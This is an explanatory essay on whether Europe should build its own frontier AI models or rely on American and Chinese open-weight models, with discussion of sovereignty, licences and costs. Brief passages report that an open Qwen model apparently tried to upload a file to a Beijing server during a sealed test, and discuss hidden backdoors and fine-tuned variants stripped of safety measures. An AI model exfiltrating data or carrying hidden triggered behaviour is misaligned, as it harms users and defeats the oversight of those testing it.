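# Should Europe build its own frontier AI models when foreign open-weight models are close behind?

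## Sovereign models, open-weight models and what Europe has now

General-purpose AI models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that write code, answer customers and search company records. Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make the strongest models and sell access to them over the internet. A few Chinese companies make models that trail the American ones by some months, and they publish most of them for anyone to download. Europe has one company that trains very large general-purpose models, Mistral in Paris, and several publicly funded projects that train smaller ones. People disagree about whether European governments should pay for more, and in particular for a model that could match the American leaders.

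The dispute became more urgent in June 2026. Kaufmann (2026) reported in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that Anthropic was denying all foreign users its two top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US government had ordered it to on national security grounds. Such an order is an export control, a limit on which foreigners may receive a technology. In *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026), Jörg Bienert, whose organisation coordinates a German project to build a home-grown model, called Europe's growing dependence on American and Chinese models "dangerous".

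A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time. The lag is the number of months between a frontier model reaching some level of capability and another model reaching it.

### Weights, open models and closed models

Engineers train a model by running an enormous quantity of text through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts that text well. Training takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors for its newest model, Large 4. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) put its V4.1-Flash model at 552 billion parameters. The company distributes the model at roughly one byte per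 parameter, so the file is about 550 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external disk.

The owner of a closed model keeps the model file private. Customers send requests to the owner's servers, so the owner can raise the price, change the model or switch it off. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, though its developer usually doesn't release the training data.

The difference matters when an owner withdraws a model. In September DeepSeek retired two older models from its online service and announced that all requests for a third, V4-Pro, would go to V4.1-Flash until a newer Pro model was ready. Customers of the service had no choice about the change, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro could keep using it.

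In December 2026 the main makers line up as follows.

| Group | Makers and models | Access for a European user |
|---|---|---|
| American, closed | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5), OpenAI (GPT-6 series), Google (Gemini 4) | Only as an online service |
| Chinese, open-weight | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash), Z.ai (GLM-5.3), Alibaba (smaller Qwen4 models; the flagship Qwen4-Max is closed) | Download, or online service |
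| American, open-weight | Amazon (Ergo), Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | Download |
| European, open-weight | Mistral (Large 4), the SOOFI consortium (Soofi S), Tilde (TildeOpen), the Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | Download; for Large 4 also an online service |

Europe's entry in the table, Large 4, is the weakest in capability. It scored 26 on an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, when the best closed model stood at 58. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close before. Moonshot released the model's weights in early November.

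When Mistral previewed Large 4 in early October, its more modest ambition was to have the strongest open-weight model outside China (Euronews, *What to know about Mistral's ML4 as it bets on EU sovereignty*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo overtook it about eight weeks later, at least on the tests that Amazon (2026) chose when it released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon ran most of those tests itself, but one result came from an independent leaderboard for automating office work, where Ergo scored 70.0 and Large 4 scored 57.8.

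### What a holder of weights can and cannot do

Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on servers under one's own control. The software is easy to set up. DeepSeek's download page gives two commands, one to install a program that serves models and one to start it. The hardware is harder to get. Large 4 in its standard form needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, and a compressed version needs four of its GB300s, so Cornelißen concludes that for most teams self-hosting means using a data centre or a hosting firm. Prompts and documents stay on machines the user controls, and the developer cannot end the arrangement because nobody can recall weights after their release. That protects the user, but CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a policy submission from a Brussels think tank, treats it as a problem because copies of a dangerous model also stay in circulation.

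Anyone who holds a model's weights can also test it in a sealed environment for as long as they like. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Canadian company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during such a test. An outsider testing a closed model can do little more than send it questions and read the answers.

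Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, or a ministry on its own case files, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning works just as well for changes the developer doesn't want. CFG points to thousands of freely available variants from which users have removed the safety measures.

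In distillation, a technique related to fine-tuning, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This makes a model's nationality harder to determine than the table suggests. When the US government barred DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement this autumn, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, could not tell whether the order also covered models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family.

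The download leaves out the training data, among other things. Ermisch criticises both DeepSeek and Mistral for this, and adds that DeepSeek's users cannot know what someone may have censored. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, on the model before Large 4, supports the complaint against Mistral. It lists no information about the data for either the main training or the later tuning. Without the data it is also harder to rule out a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition.

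Downloading an open-weight model also gives no right to the next version. Alibaba released the weights of its earlier Qwen flagships, but on 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, as a closed model. Less than three weeks later it released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local deployment. A company that built its systems around the big Qwen models can therefore keep using the old one, and may be able to use the small new one, but it can use the current flagship only through Alibaba. Governments may also come to influence which models companies share. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get official approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Open-source technology would get that approval automatically,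 and Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown.

Fixes raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Mistral has said that Large 4 could make cyberattacks easier and that it will tighten the model's safeguards over the coming months. Organisations that host the model themselves will get the improvement only if they download a new version.

### Four degrees of sovereignty

Euronews' *Which European countries are building their own sovereign AI* (2025) defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to develop, host, deploy and govern systems made at home for its own citizens. Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, gave Kaufmann a looser definition, under which a country is digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to buy the rest. A government that runs a downloaded Chinese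 model has no sovereign AI by the Euronews definition, but its country may still be digitally sovereign by Rohleder's if it chose the model freely and has substantial capabilities in other key technologies.

A fully sovereign model is one that a state or region can run, inspect, alter and replace without a foreign party's consent. Hardly any model meets this definition, so it is more useful to split sovereignty into four degrees and check each one separately.

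1. The provider is under European law. Customers can enforce their contracts in European courts, European regulators can inspect the company, and a foreign government has no direct power to order it to stop serving them.
2. The model runs on European machines, meaning machines that a European organisation controls. An American company's data centre in Ireland does not count, because the company can still switch the service off from home.
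3. Europeans can alter it. They hold the weights, and the licence lets them fine-tune the model and use the result.
4. Europeans can build its successor. The people, data, know-how and compute for the next version are in Europe, so that a decision in Washington or Beijing would not leave Europe with an ageing model and no replacement.

A model can meet a later degree on this list without meeting an earlier one. If a bank in Frankfurt downloads and self-hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model runs on European machines and the bank can fine-tune it, so it meets the second and third degrees. It fails on European law because Moonshot is a Chinese company. The harm to the bank is limited because Moonshot never sees the bank's data and has no service to cut off, but the bank has no supplier to sue or to call when something breaks. The model fails completely on the successor, since the bank will get a Kimi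 K4 only if Moonshot makes one and chooses to release it.

CFG argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another." Measured by the four degrees, this is right about the future but overstates the present dependency. A European company that rents a closed American model can lose access overnight, as happened in June, while one that holds Chinese weights can lose only future improvements. How much those improvements are worth depends on how quickly models become outdated.

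Large 4 meets the first degree, since Mistral is a French company. Whether it meets the second depends on where the customer buys it. Mistral offers it on its own service and as a download, but a European firm that uses it through Microsoft's Foundry is again relying on an American company. Mistral's licence allows most users to use, change, retrain and pass on the weights. Companies that sell access to models as a service need separate permission from Mistral for any commercial use.

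Under that exception, a European hosting company needs Mistral's consent before it can offer Large 4. This matters because most organisations cannot afford the hardware for a trillion-parameter model and will rent access from a host. DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash under the open-source MIT licence, which has no such condition, so a small European cloud company is freer to sell the Chinese model than the French one. Cornelißen notes that Moonshot requires a separate agreement for the older Kimi K3 only from groups with revenue above $20 million.

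Mistral differs most from the Chinese developers in that its next model can be built in Europe. It trained Large 4 "from scratch on European infrastructure", in its own data centres, and the same staff can train another model. However, the processors are Nvidia's, so the next model still depends on American chip exports. Customers also have no more claim on Mistral's next weights than on Alibaba's, because Mistral too keeps some of its models proprietary. If Mistral kept the weights of its next flagship private, Europe would retain the ability to build models but lose the third degree.

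The ownership of a European developer can also change. The German developer Aleph Alpha, which presented a specialised language model for public administration and industry in October, has agreed with Cohere to build a transatlantic company for sovereign AI, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Its customers may reasonably ask whose law will govern the combined firm.

### The kinds of European programme

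European efforts take four main forms. Only one, the private laboratory, is trying to compete with the best open-weight models. Mistral, for example, raises money from investors, including the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML with a reported 11% stake, and earns revenue by selling models and services.

National consortia bring together universities, institutes and small companies, usually with public money, to train an open model for the country's industry and administration. Germany's SOOFI consists of six research institutes and two start-ups. In March 2026 it began training on up to 1,024 processors at a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich. The resulting model, Soofi S, has 30 billion parameters, compared with Large 4's trillion. On its website, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, the consortium describes tests with industrial partners and says it has not yet made the model generally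 available, but in September Ermisch described the weights as publicly accessible.

Soofi S is nonetheless the closest Europe has to a model that meets all four degrees. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the release includes the weights, some intermediate versions, the training settings, the training and evaluation code and an account of every data source. Bienert says, "We publish the data that would be needed to recreate the model," but according to the paper, the consortium promises only aggregate statistics and the exact proportions in the mix for text it licensed commercially. An outsider could therefore follow the method closely but could not repeat the training run on identical data.

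Models built around a language that the big developers serve poorly are smaller still. Tilde, a Latvian company, launched the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen in September 2025. Training it took two million processor-hours on LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland. Italy has Minerva, from Sapienza University of Rome, and Poland, Spain, the Netherlands and Portugal each have their own project. The developers of these models care more about good Polish or Catalan than about top coding scores. Large 4 handles all the official languages of the EU.

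Public compute is the fourth form, though it doesn't produce a model by itself. The EU funds 19 AI factories, sites built around public supercomputers, where start-ups and small companies get free processor time. The European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape* cites TildeOpen as an early result. The EU also plans AI gigafactories, much larger sites meant for training the biggest models. The stated aim of another scheme, the Frontier AI Initiative, is to build a European frontier model, but no public programme has produced one so far.

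A ministry in Madrid or Warsaw can therefore download a strong Chinese model, months behind the best, for free today, run it in its own building and retrain it on its own files. It can also keep the model as a fallback in case it loses access to a better American one. No available European model is as capable. The case for spending public money on building one has to rest on the two degrees that a downloaded model does not meet, European law and the ability to make a successor, and on any other benefits of doing the work at home.

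## The case for building European frontier models

Arthur Mensch, the co-founder and chief executive of Mistral, published the best-known argument for building on 15 October 2026, in a LinkedIn essay titled "Build or surrender". A month earlier, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had argued in her State of the Union address that Europe could profit from frontier AI without developing it. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, Mensch called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He wrote that it would lock Europe into "a regime of economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations". Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, took the same side, mainly because he wants the profits from AI to stay in Europe.

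### The argument of "Build or surrender"

Mensch argues from the history of the internet, where European companies built applications and left the platforms to others. They now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and he expects the same to happen with AI. Five days after the essay, he said on a talk show that Europe would get the "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models.

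The precedent is good evidence that renting a platform gets expensive, but weaker evidence that Europe could have avoided the expense by deciding to build. European governments and companies tried to create a sovereign cloud, Gaia-X, but the common view is that it fell far short, according to 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay. Customers can also replace a model more easily than a cloud platform that holds all their data and programs. According to the same commentary, the German search engine Ecosia recently swapped Mistral's models for Chinese open-weight ones on European servers and halved its costs.

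Mensch thinks AI will nevertheless give platform owners more power than the internet did. The internet runs on open protocols, shared technical rules that nobody owns, whereas a model's owner can raise its price, restrict its uses and withdraw versions, and everyone who has built on it has to accept the changes. His example is the suspension of Anthropic's strongest models in June, which he stresses was not decided in Europe or for European reasons. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* covers a related complaint he made in July. He claimed that companies selling closed models store their customers' data, and that some of them "have a track record of going after their most successful customers" with what they learn.

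These objections apply to closed models, but not to weights that a company has already downloaded. Mensch therefore needs a separate argument against self-hosting Kimi or DeepSeek. He grants that users can download, run and inspect such models, but argues that they still depend on the developer, because people who contribute nothing to a model have no say in what its developer releases next, when, or under which licence.

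Developers have changed their minds about openness before. The Chinese commentary notes that OpenAI began as an open organisation and that Meta's early Llama licence excluded companies with very large numbers of users. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, agrees with Mensch on this point and adds that the makers of Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, can change the conditions in their licences for the next version. A month after the essay, Alibaba kept its new flagship closed.

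Cornelißen then applies the same reasoning to Mistral. When the company presented Large 4 on 6 October, it promised the weights by the end of the month and named no licence, and on 26 October users were still waiting for both. Mistral released the weights within days, but it chose the timing and the terms. Cornelißen writes that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, except that European law applies to it, which he counts as a real advantage. Mensch's sentence about dependence therefore also applies to Mistral's customers. It makes more sense as a point about Europe as a whole, because European governments can regulate, fund or buy from a developer in Paris but have no such influence over one in Beijing.

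In the last part of the essay, on state security, Mensch argues that a government has to be able to inspect the systems it uses, adapt them, and count on keeping them. After Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed", Mensch answered that Europe's adversaries use the technology, so "we do need to have our own capabilities", according to Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem*. His co-founder Guillaume Lample told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that companies can build their cyber defences on an open-weight model without fearing that its owner will suddenly retire it.

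Lample's point supports open weights from any country. A ministry that runs a downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks only a full inspection of the model and a guarantee of a newer version. That guarantee may matter a great deal in cyber defence, because attackers will use newer models as soon as they can get them.

### Why two researchers think specialised models are not enough

Christian Cyron directs an institute for materials modelling at the German research centre Hereon, and Jenia Jitsev heads a machine-learning laboratory at Forschungszentrum Jülich. Both centres belong to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation. In *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own, open frontier models*, they call the use of American and Chinese open-weight models "legitimate and important". They still think that Europe must be able to develop its own general-purpose frontier models,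 and that models for narrow tasks cannot replace them. They give four reasons.

The first argument for building European frontier models is access. Like Mensch, Cyron and Jitsev point out that nobody guarantees the next set of weights. They add that nobody has shown that an older open model can be adapted to match the next generation. If that is right, fine-tuning the last available Kimi model would not make up for losing access to its successors. They call the danger existential, though they estimate neither how likely it is nor what it would cost. The harm would also vary by user. A tax office that sorts letters with a two-year-old model may never notice the loss, while a laboratory that competes with American ones to discover drugs would notice quickly.

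Their second reason is that Europe has to understand the risks of models on which its economy and administration will rely by the 2030s. A model's behaviour depends largely on its training data and methods, which are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out from the weights. They argue that only people who have built at least some frontier models know enough detail to assess one properly. This reason would hold even if Washington and Beijing never withheld anything. However, while engineers who have trained a large model will know better where to look for problems in Kimi, they still won't know what data and methods Moonshot used.

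Cyron and Jitsev also expect developers of frontier models to see new opportunities sooner. These developers can use a new model before anyone else and withhold it for as long as they wish, and many uses of a technology first become clear at the frontier. But only the leader gets this advantage, so a European developer that reached a capability six months after OpenAI started selling it would discover little that OpenAI's customers had not already found.

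Finally, they regard building a robust general-purpose model as a subject for basic research, and one that public science cannot study properly while companies keep their methods private. Researchers need an open training pipeline, meaning the data, code and settings for the whole process. The small Soofi S comes close to offering one, but nobody in Europe offers one for a model near the frontier. That would not change even if Mistral caught up with OpenAI next year, because Mistral does not release its training data. The researchers' fourth reason would still stand, and so would much of their second.

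### A case for European models that does not need the frontier

Anselm Küsters of the Centrum für Europäische Politik, a German think tank, also wants Europe to use its own models, but he thinks good ones already exist. His *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* replies to an article in *The Economist* that recommended Chinese open-weight models to Europeans as nearly as strong as the American ones, much cheaper, and insurance against being locked out by the Trump administration. Küsters accepts that they offer some insurance. But he objects that China could also lock Europe out during a crisis over Taiwan, and that a backdoor in a Chinese model might survive safety training and activate at that moment. He also worries about the models' political slant.

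He reassures readers that Mistral and others sell models "perfectly adequate for most industrial applications", but gives no figures to support this. He also refers to research showing that small models tuned for a specialised industrial task often beat large general ones at it.

If Küsters is right, the case for a European frontier model is weaker, because a factory that does well with a modest model today would lose little if Beijing or Washington held back the next generation. His reasoning supports the cheaper option of European companies and governments buying the European models already on offer. He compared those models with Chinese ones, but a company that fears Chinese backdoors can now download Amazon's Ergo instead.

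Küsters and the two Helmholtz researchers disagree less than they seem to, because he is discussing the tasks a manufacturer has now, while they are discussing where the underlying technology will come from. A company that tunes a small model for its own machines has to start from a model somebody else trained, and the quality of that model depends on how good the general models are. If Europeans stop making general models, they will have to get these starting models from abroad.

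### Match the frontier, stay close to it, or keep the ability to build

Supporters of European models use "build" to mean three different goals. The first is to match the frontier, with a European model as good as the world's best. The second is to stay close, with a European model that trails the best by a tolerable number of months. The third is to keep the ability to build, which means keeping the people, know-how, data and compute needed to train a large model, even if nobody would choose that model over an American one. These goals differ enormously in cost and in the evidence that Europe can reach them.

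The language of matching the United States and China is easy to find. An open letter by 59 founders and scientists, The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), ends with a chapter headed "A Strategy to Compete and Win". The signatories want AI money in the next EU budget "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing". Kostanic's *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (2026) lists Kutylowski, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion among them. In practice, they ask for simpler company law, more capital for growing firms, a dedicated AI budget, elite research institutes and a strategy reviewed by heads of government. Most of these would help just as much with goals more modest than matching.

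Mensch, too, talks about matching when he addresses the general public. He told French radio on 8 October that Mistral was only a few months from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). His company told Ortiz that Large 4 was comparable to the best closed models. Large 4 scores less than half as much as the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, which does not support that claim.

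Lack of compute is the obvious obstacle. Kostanic cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the EU held roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, against about 72% for the United States. *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*, from Letters from Prometheus, calls for building the largest data centre in the world. It argues that a campus planned near Paris, with an investment of around €8.5 billion, would be the largest if it opened today but will be only mid-sized by the time it is complete in 2030.

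Mistral's evidence better supports the goal of staying close to the frontier. By 29 October the company was claiming, in a Fortune headline, "frontier" performance "among open models" for coding agents and cyber defence, which is a much narrower claim. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) credits Large 4 with moving France into third place among countries for the strength of its AI, but the ranking doesn't show how far third place is from second.

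The best reason for wanting to be a close second comes from the Chinese commentary, which compares Mistral to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In the 1990s, critics asked why Europe should pay for Galileo when everyone could use the American GPS for free. But until 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it could have done so again. Galileo arrived late and over budget, and it failed for several days in 2019, but once it worked, Europeans could turn down American terms they would previously have had to accept. According to the commentary, Mistral does not need to lead the world either, because a supplier that can step in at any time keeps prices down for all of Europe.

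The comparison with Galileo holds only partly. Europe can keep a copy of Kimi as a backup, which it could not do with GPS, and free Chinese weights already keep prices down. But Europe doesn't control Kimi's upkeep as it does Galileo's, where European agencies launch the replacement satellites.

Cyron and Jitsev conclude that Germany and Europe need to "be capable of building their own frontier models". Their reasons, which concern risk and research, support having skilled people more than having a winning product. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, made a similar point in a comment under Mensch's essay. He wrote that young researchers learn the fundamentals at frontier laboratories and that many start-up founders come from them. He added that robots will need the same infrastructure as language models. The Chinese commentary adds that papers seldom describe the most valuable skills,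 such as how to coordinate tens of thousands of chips or rescue a failing training run.

Mistral's history complicates this. One of its three founders came from Google DeepMind's Paris office and the other two from Meta's lab there, so American companies trained the people who now lead Europe's effort to compete with them. According to the commentary, however, a foreign headquarters can close a branch whenever it likes and keeps the core know-how at home. That may well be true of know-how about the very latest methods, but the founders evidently learned enough to start a company that can train a trillion-parameter model.

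Public money is currently funding a goal between staying close to the frontier and keeping the ability to train large models. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. Large 4 has more than twice as many parameters, but the smaller DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is stronger than Large 4, so size alone is a weak guide to capability. Training skills also fade without practice, so even the least ambitious goal means paying for large training runs repeatedly.

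### From dependence to a reason to build

Europe depends on foreign models, but it also depends on foreign suppliers for many other things that nobody proposes to make at home. Dependence becomes a reason to build when losing access is likely enough and harmful enough to justify the expense, and when a European model would reduce the harm.

The value of a European model as insurance against a cut-off depends heavily on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose a programme cost €3 billion a year, the sum Mistral raised from investors in September. If the chance of a serious cut-off were one in ten each year, the programme would break even as insurance only if a European model saved Europe €30 billion each time one happened. If the chance were one in two, €6 billion would be enough. The Chinese commentator guesses that going without Mistral would cost Europe far more than €3 billion in higher prices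 and added risk, and he says openly that this is a guess. Mensch claims a much larger loss, that of Europe's place in the world, but gives no calculation.

The benefit of a European model in a cut-off also depends on the next-best fallback. If the US government cut off every closed American model tomorrow, a European company could switch to a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger than Large 4. A European model would therefore not help that company at first. An organisation that refuses to run Chinese models would use Ergo instead, and Large 4 would initially add little there too. The benefit would grow as the downloaded models aged and European developers released better ones, so the argument depends on a cut-off that lasts for many months or years, whereas the June suspension lasted eighteen days.

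The case for building also depends on the risk that Europe loses access to nearly all new open-weight models at once. Alibaba's decision to keep one model closed does little harm while Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Amazon and Nvidia keep releasing open ones. But all of these companies are Chinese or American, so orders from those two governments could stop the releases.

People disagree about how likely such orders are. The Belgian author Jo Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that "no superpower can actually afford to use these AI superweapons" without bringing down the world order. He is thinking of deliberate domination, but the American order in June cut off European users for national security reasons. A government can do Europe serious damage while thinking mainly about its own safety, so a cut-off is more likely than Caudron's argument suggests.

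Companies can also take cheaper precautions. Cornelißen advises them to write their software so that they can replace the underlying model, to keep their instructions and tests independent of any one provider, and to choose a replacement they could run themselves. These steps would limit the harm from most sudden cut-offs at little expense, but they would not secure access to the next generation of models. The benefits that Cyron, Jitsev and Sitzmann describe are easier to defend, since Europe would gain them every year even if no one cut it off. They support keeping the ability to build models, and perhaps staying close to the frontier, but hardly spending what it would take to match OpenAI.

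Mensch's company sells what he recommends. According to French Tech Journal, he told French lawmakers in May that Mistral aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 and made about 75% of its sales in Europe. Its customers include the French armed forces. Cornelißen notes that the other side has interests too. Max Junestrand, who considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic, runs Legora, a Swedish legal-software company built on models it buys. Cyron and Jitsev work at public research centres that might receive some of the money. These interests do not make any of the arguments wrong, since readers can check the reasoning without trusting its source.

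Mensch's October essay centres on the power of model owners to dictate terms, which seems to conflict with what he was saying in January. According to Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026), he told an interviewer in Davos that the value lies in adapting a model to a customer's needs and controlling how it runs. AI Productivity's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch* summarises a podcast in which he described models as commodities that about ten laboratories can build, with no lasting edge for any of them. If buyers can choose among ten similar suppliers, no single owner has much power over them. The two positions are compatible if nearly all ten laboratories sit under two governments, either of which can restrict its own. On that reading, Europe needs one supplier under its own law that is good enough to switch to, but not the best model in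 the world.

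## The case for using foreign models instead

Ursula von der Leyen gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, which Mensch answered a month later. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology," she said, adding that Europe could still get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift.

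A year earlier, in *State of the Union 2025 Address*, von der Leyen (2025) had called a European AI "essential for our future independence". She expected it to serve everything from healthcare to defence, and she praised the planned AI gigafactories, where start-ups would develop and train their next models. She did not promise a model to match the American ones in that passage, so the reversal is smaller than it looks from the two quotations. Still, she presented making models as part of European independence in 2025 and leadership in making them as optional in 2026.

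Events in between seem to favour the older position, since in June 2026 Washington cut Europeans off from Anthropic's strongest models. Von der Leyen (2026) also still worried about dependence. Earlier in the same speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, she warned of "dangerous dependencies" on China, which supplies more than 80% of many critical raw materials, and announced a European corporation to buy and stockpile them. Europe can stockpile AI models too, and far more cheaply. Downloaded weights go out of date, unlike rare earths, but using them doesn't deplete the stock.

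Von der Leyen's own reasons had more to do with data. On 13 November, as she arrived at an informal EU summit in Dublin, she said that European industry holds high-quality data that Europe can use to make its own AI applications, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the address, lists health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space as sectors where industrial AI has potential and "we have the data". The thinking is that anyone can get a strong general-purpose model, but only the manufacturer has twenty years of records on how its turbines fail, and it can combine those records with any model.

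The Commission has nonetheless put money into building models. Three months before the speech, it picked the consortium led by Domyn to train a large open model. That fits with what von der Leyen said if the model has a purpose other than matching the frontier.

### What the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposes

Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, has been the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June. At a private seminar on 4 September, he told the 27 commissioners to use AI to lift Europe's slow productivity and said that racing to build the best models mattered less, according to a Politico report relayed in *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week earlier, a Commission expert had briefed the commissioners' heads of cabinet in similar terms. In slides, the expert conceded that the US and China may lead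 on models and computing power, and suggested looser rules for driverless car trials, protected pools of health data for tailoring treatments, and a digital adviser for farmers. All three depend more on European rules and records than on where the underlying model was trained.

Snabe's appointment drew criticism over conflicts of interest. Siemens stands to gain if public policy favours adoption, because it sells its own industrial AI agent, Eigen.

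On 30 November Snabe gave von der Leyen a blueprint titled "Europe's Industrial AI Opportunity". According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), it examines the EU's strength and sovereignty in four layers of industrial AI (AI models, governance, energy and compute, and semiconductors) and proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. EUbusiness names several of these, including a larger European share of the world's compute, a stronger position in advanced chips, AI for preventive healthcare and precision farming, and responsible defence systems. It doesn't name a European frontier model. The only measure it mentions that deals directly with models is certification, which checks models regardless of who made them.

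American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and European developers, including British ones, two, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Snabe's answer, according to the report, is to leave the contest over general-purpose models and bet on industrial AI, because AI in the physical world needs engineering knowledge, good industrial data and places to deploy it, all of which Europe has. Snabe is also concerned with sovereignty over models, but the measures in these accounts would mostly secure other things. More compute and chips would help European organisations run and retrain models on their own machines, which are the second and third degrees of sovereignty. Building a successor model would also require more compute and chips, but they would be far from sufficient.

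The document is Snabe's own advice and is not binding. The public can comment on it until 22 January 2027, and the Commission will take stock in March.

凤凰网 objects that Europe isn't the only place with factories. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 59% of the world total, and even Siemens's Eigen has spread fastest there. Chinese manufacturers can download the same free models as German ones, so it is doubtful that Europe would get the most value from them, as von der Leyen hopes it will. But a European open-weight model would not help with that, because Chinese manufacturers could download it too. Adopting foreign models is also worthwhile even if Europe doesn't gain the most from them, since a hospital in Lyon that halves its paperwork is better off even if one in Shenzhen does the same.

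According to The National (2026), von der Leyen said at a meeting in France in August that European businesses were already adopting AI at a similar pace to their American competitors. If so, Europe has a smaller adoption gap to close than the blueprint suggests.

### Prospering below the frontier

The economic argument for using foreign models predates the current generation of Chinese ones. *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel in October 2024, made it when the Commission was planning to adapt its scientific supercomputers for AI. Bruegel expected most of the productivity gains to come well behind the frontier, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Companies would get those gains largely from smaller models, derived from a general-purpose model and tuned for one industry at far lower cost. They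 could start from freely accessible open-source models or whatever was on the market.

Bruegel also argued that money for chips would not solve the main problem, which was revenue. Microsoft can put a model into its office software and Google can put one into search, so their existing customers pay for the training. A European start-up that trained its model on a public supercomputer would still have no such product to put it in. Mistral has since shown that a European developer can find its own customers, but whether it can find enough to pay for frontier training is much less certain.

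A rough calculation in the paper shows why market size matters. Suppose digital companies make up a tenth of the economy and invest €1 trillion a year in AI, which makes the other nine tenths 3% more productive. Total output then rises by 2.7%. If the digital companies keep half of that gain, they need an economy of more than €70 trillion to recover their investment, which is roughly the size of the EU, the United States and the other advanced economies combined. A developer that could sell only in Europe would therefore need a subsidy. But the €1 trillion is a guess about what a whole industry might spend, and Mistral spends a tiny fraction of it, so the calculation is a stronger argument against matching the frontier than against staying a few months behind.

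Others, such as Max Junestrand of Legora, reach the same conclusion with fewer calculations. Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the Danish news agency Ritzau that the race would be insanely expensive and that Europe would lose it anyway. He admits that Europe risks dependence, but thinks the American companies have done it a favour by running ahead, because adapting what they developed is now cheaper and easier.

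Bruegel acknowledged that its strategy left Europe somewhat dependent on American companies. It considered this acceptable only if the EU and the US could count as a single market whose members trust each other. If they could not, Europe would have to subsidise its own infrastructure as "the price for geopolitical independence". The American export control of June 2026 was a bad sign for that trust. Bruegel also noted in passing that the dependence was limited because many models were freely available. That availability is now the strongest part of the case, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has come so close to the best closed models.

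### What public money buys when a good model is free

Even if Europe spends nothing on building models, its companies and ministries can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash or Amazon's Ergo. Anyone willing to run the best of these does not have to settle for a worse model, so a publicly funded European model deserves credit only for what it adds beyond what the best foreign model already offers.

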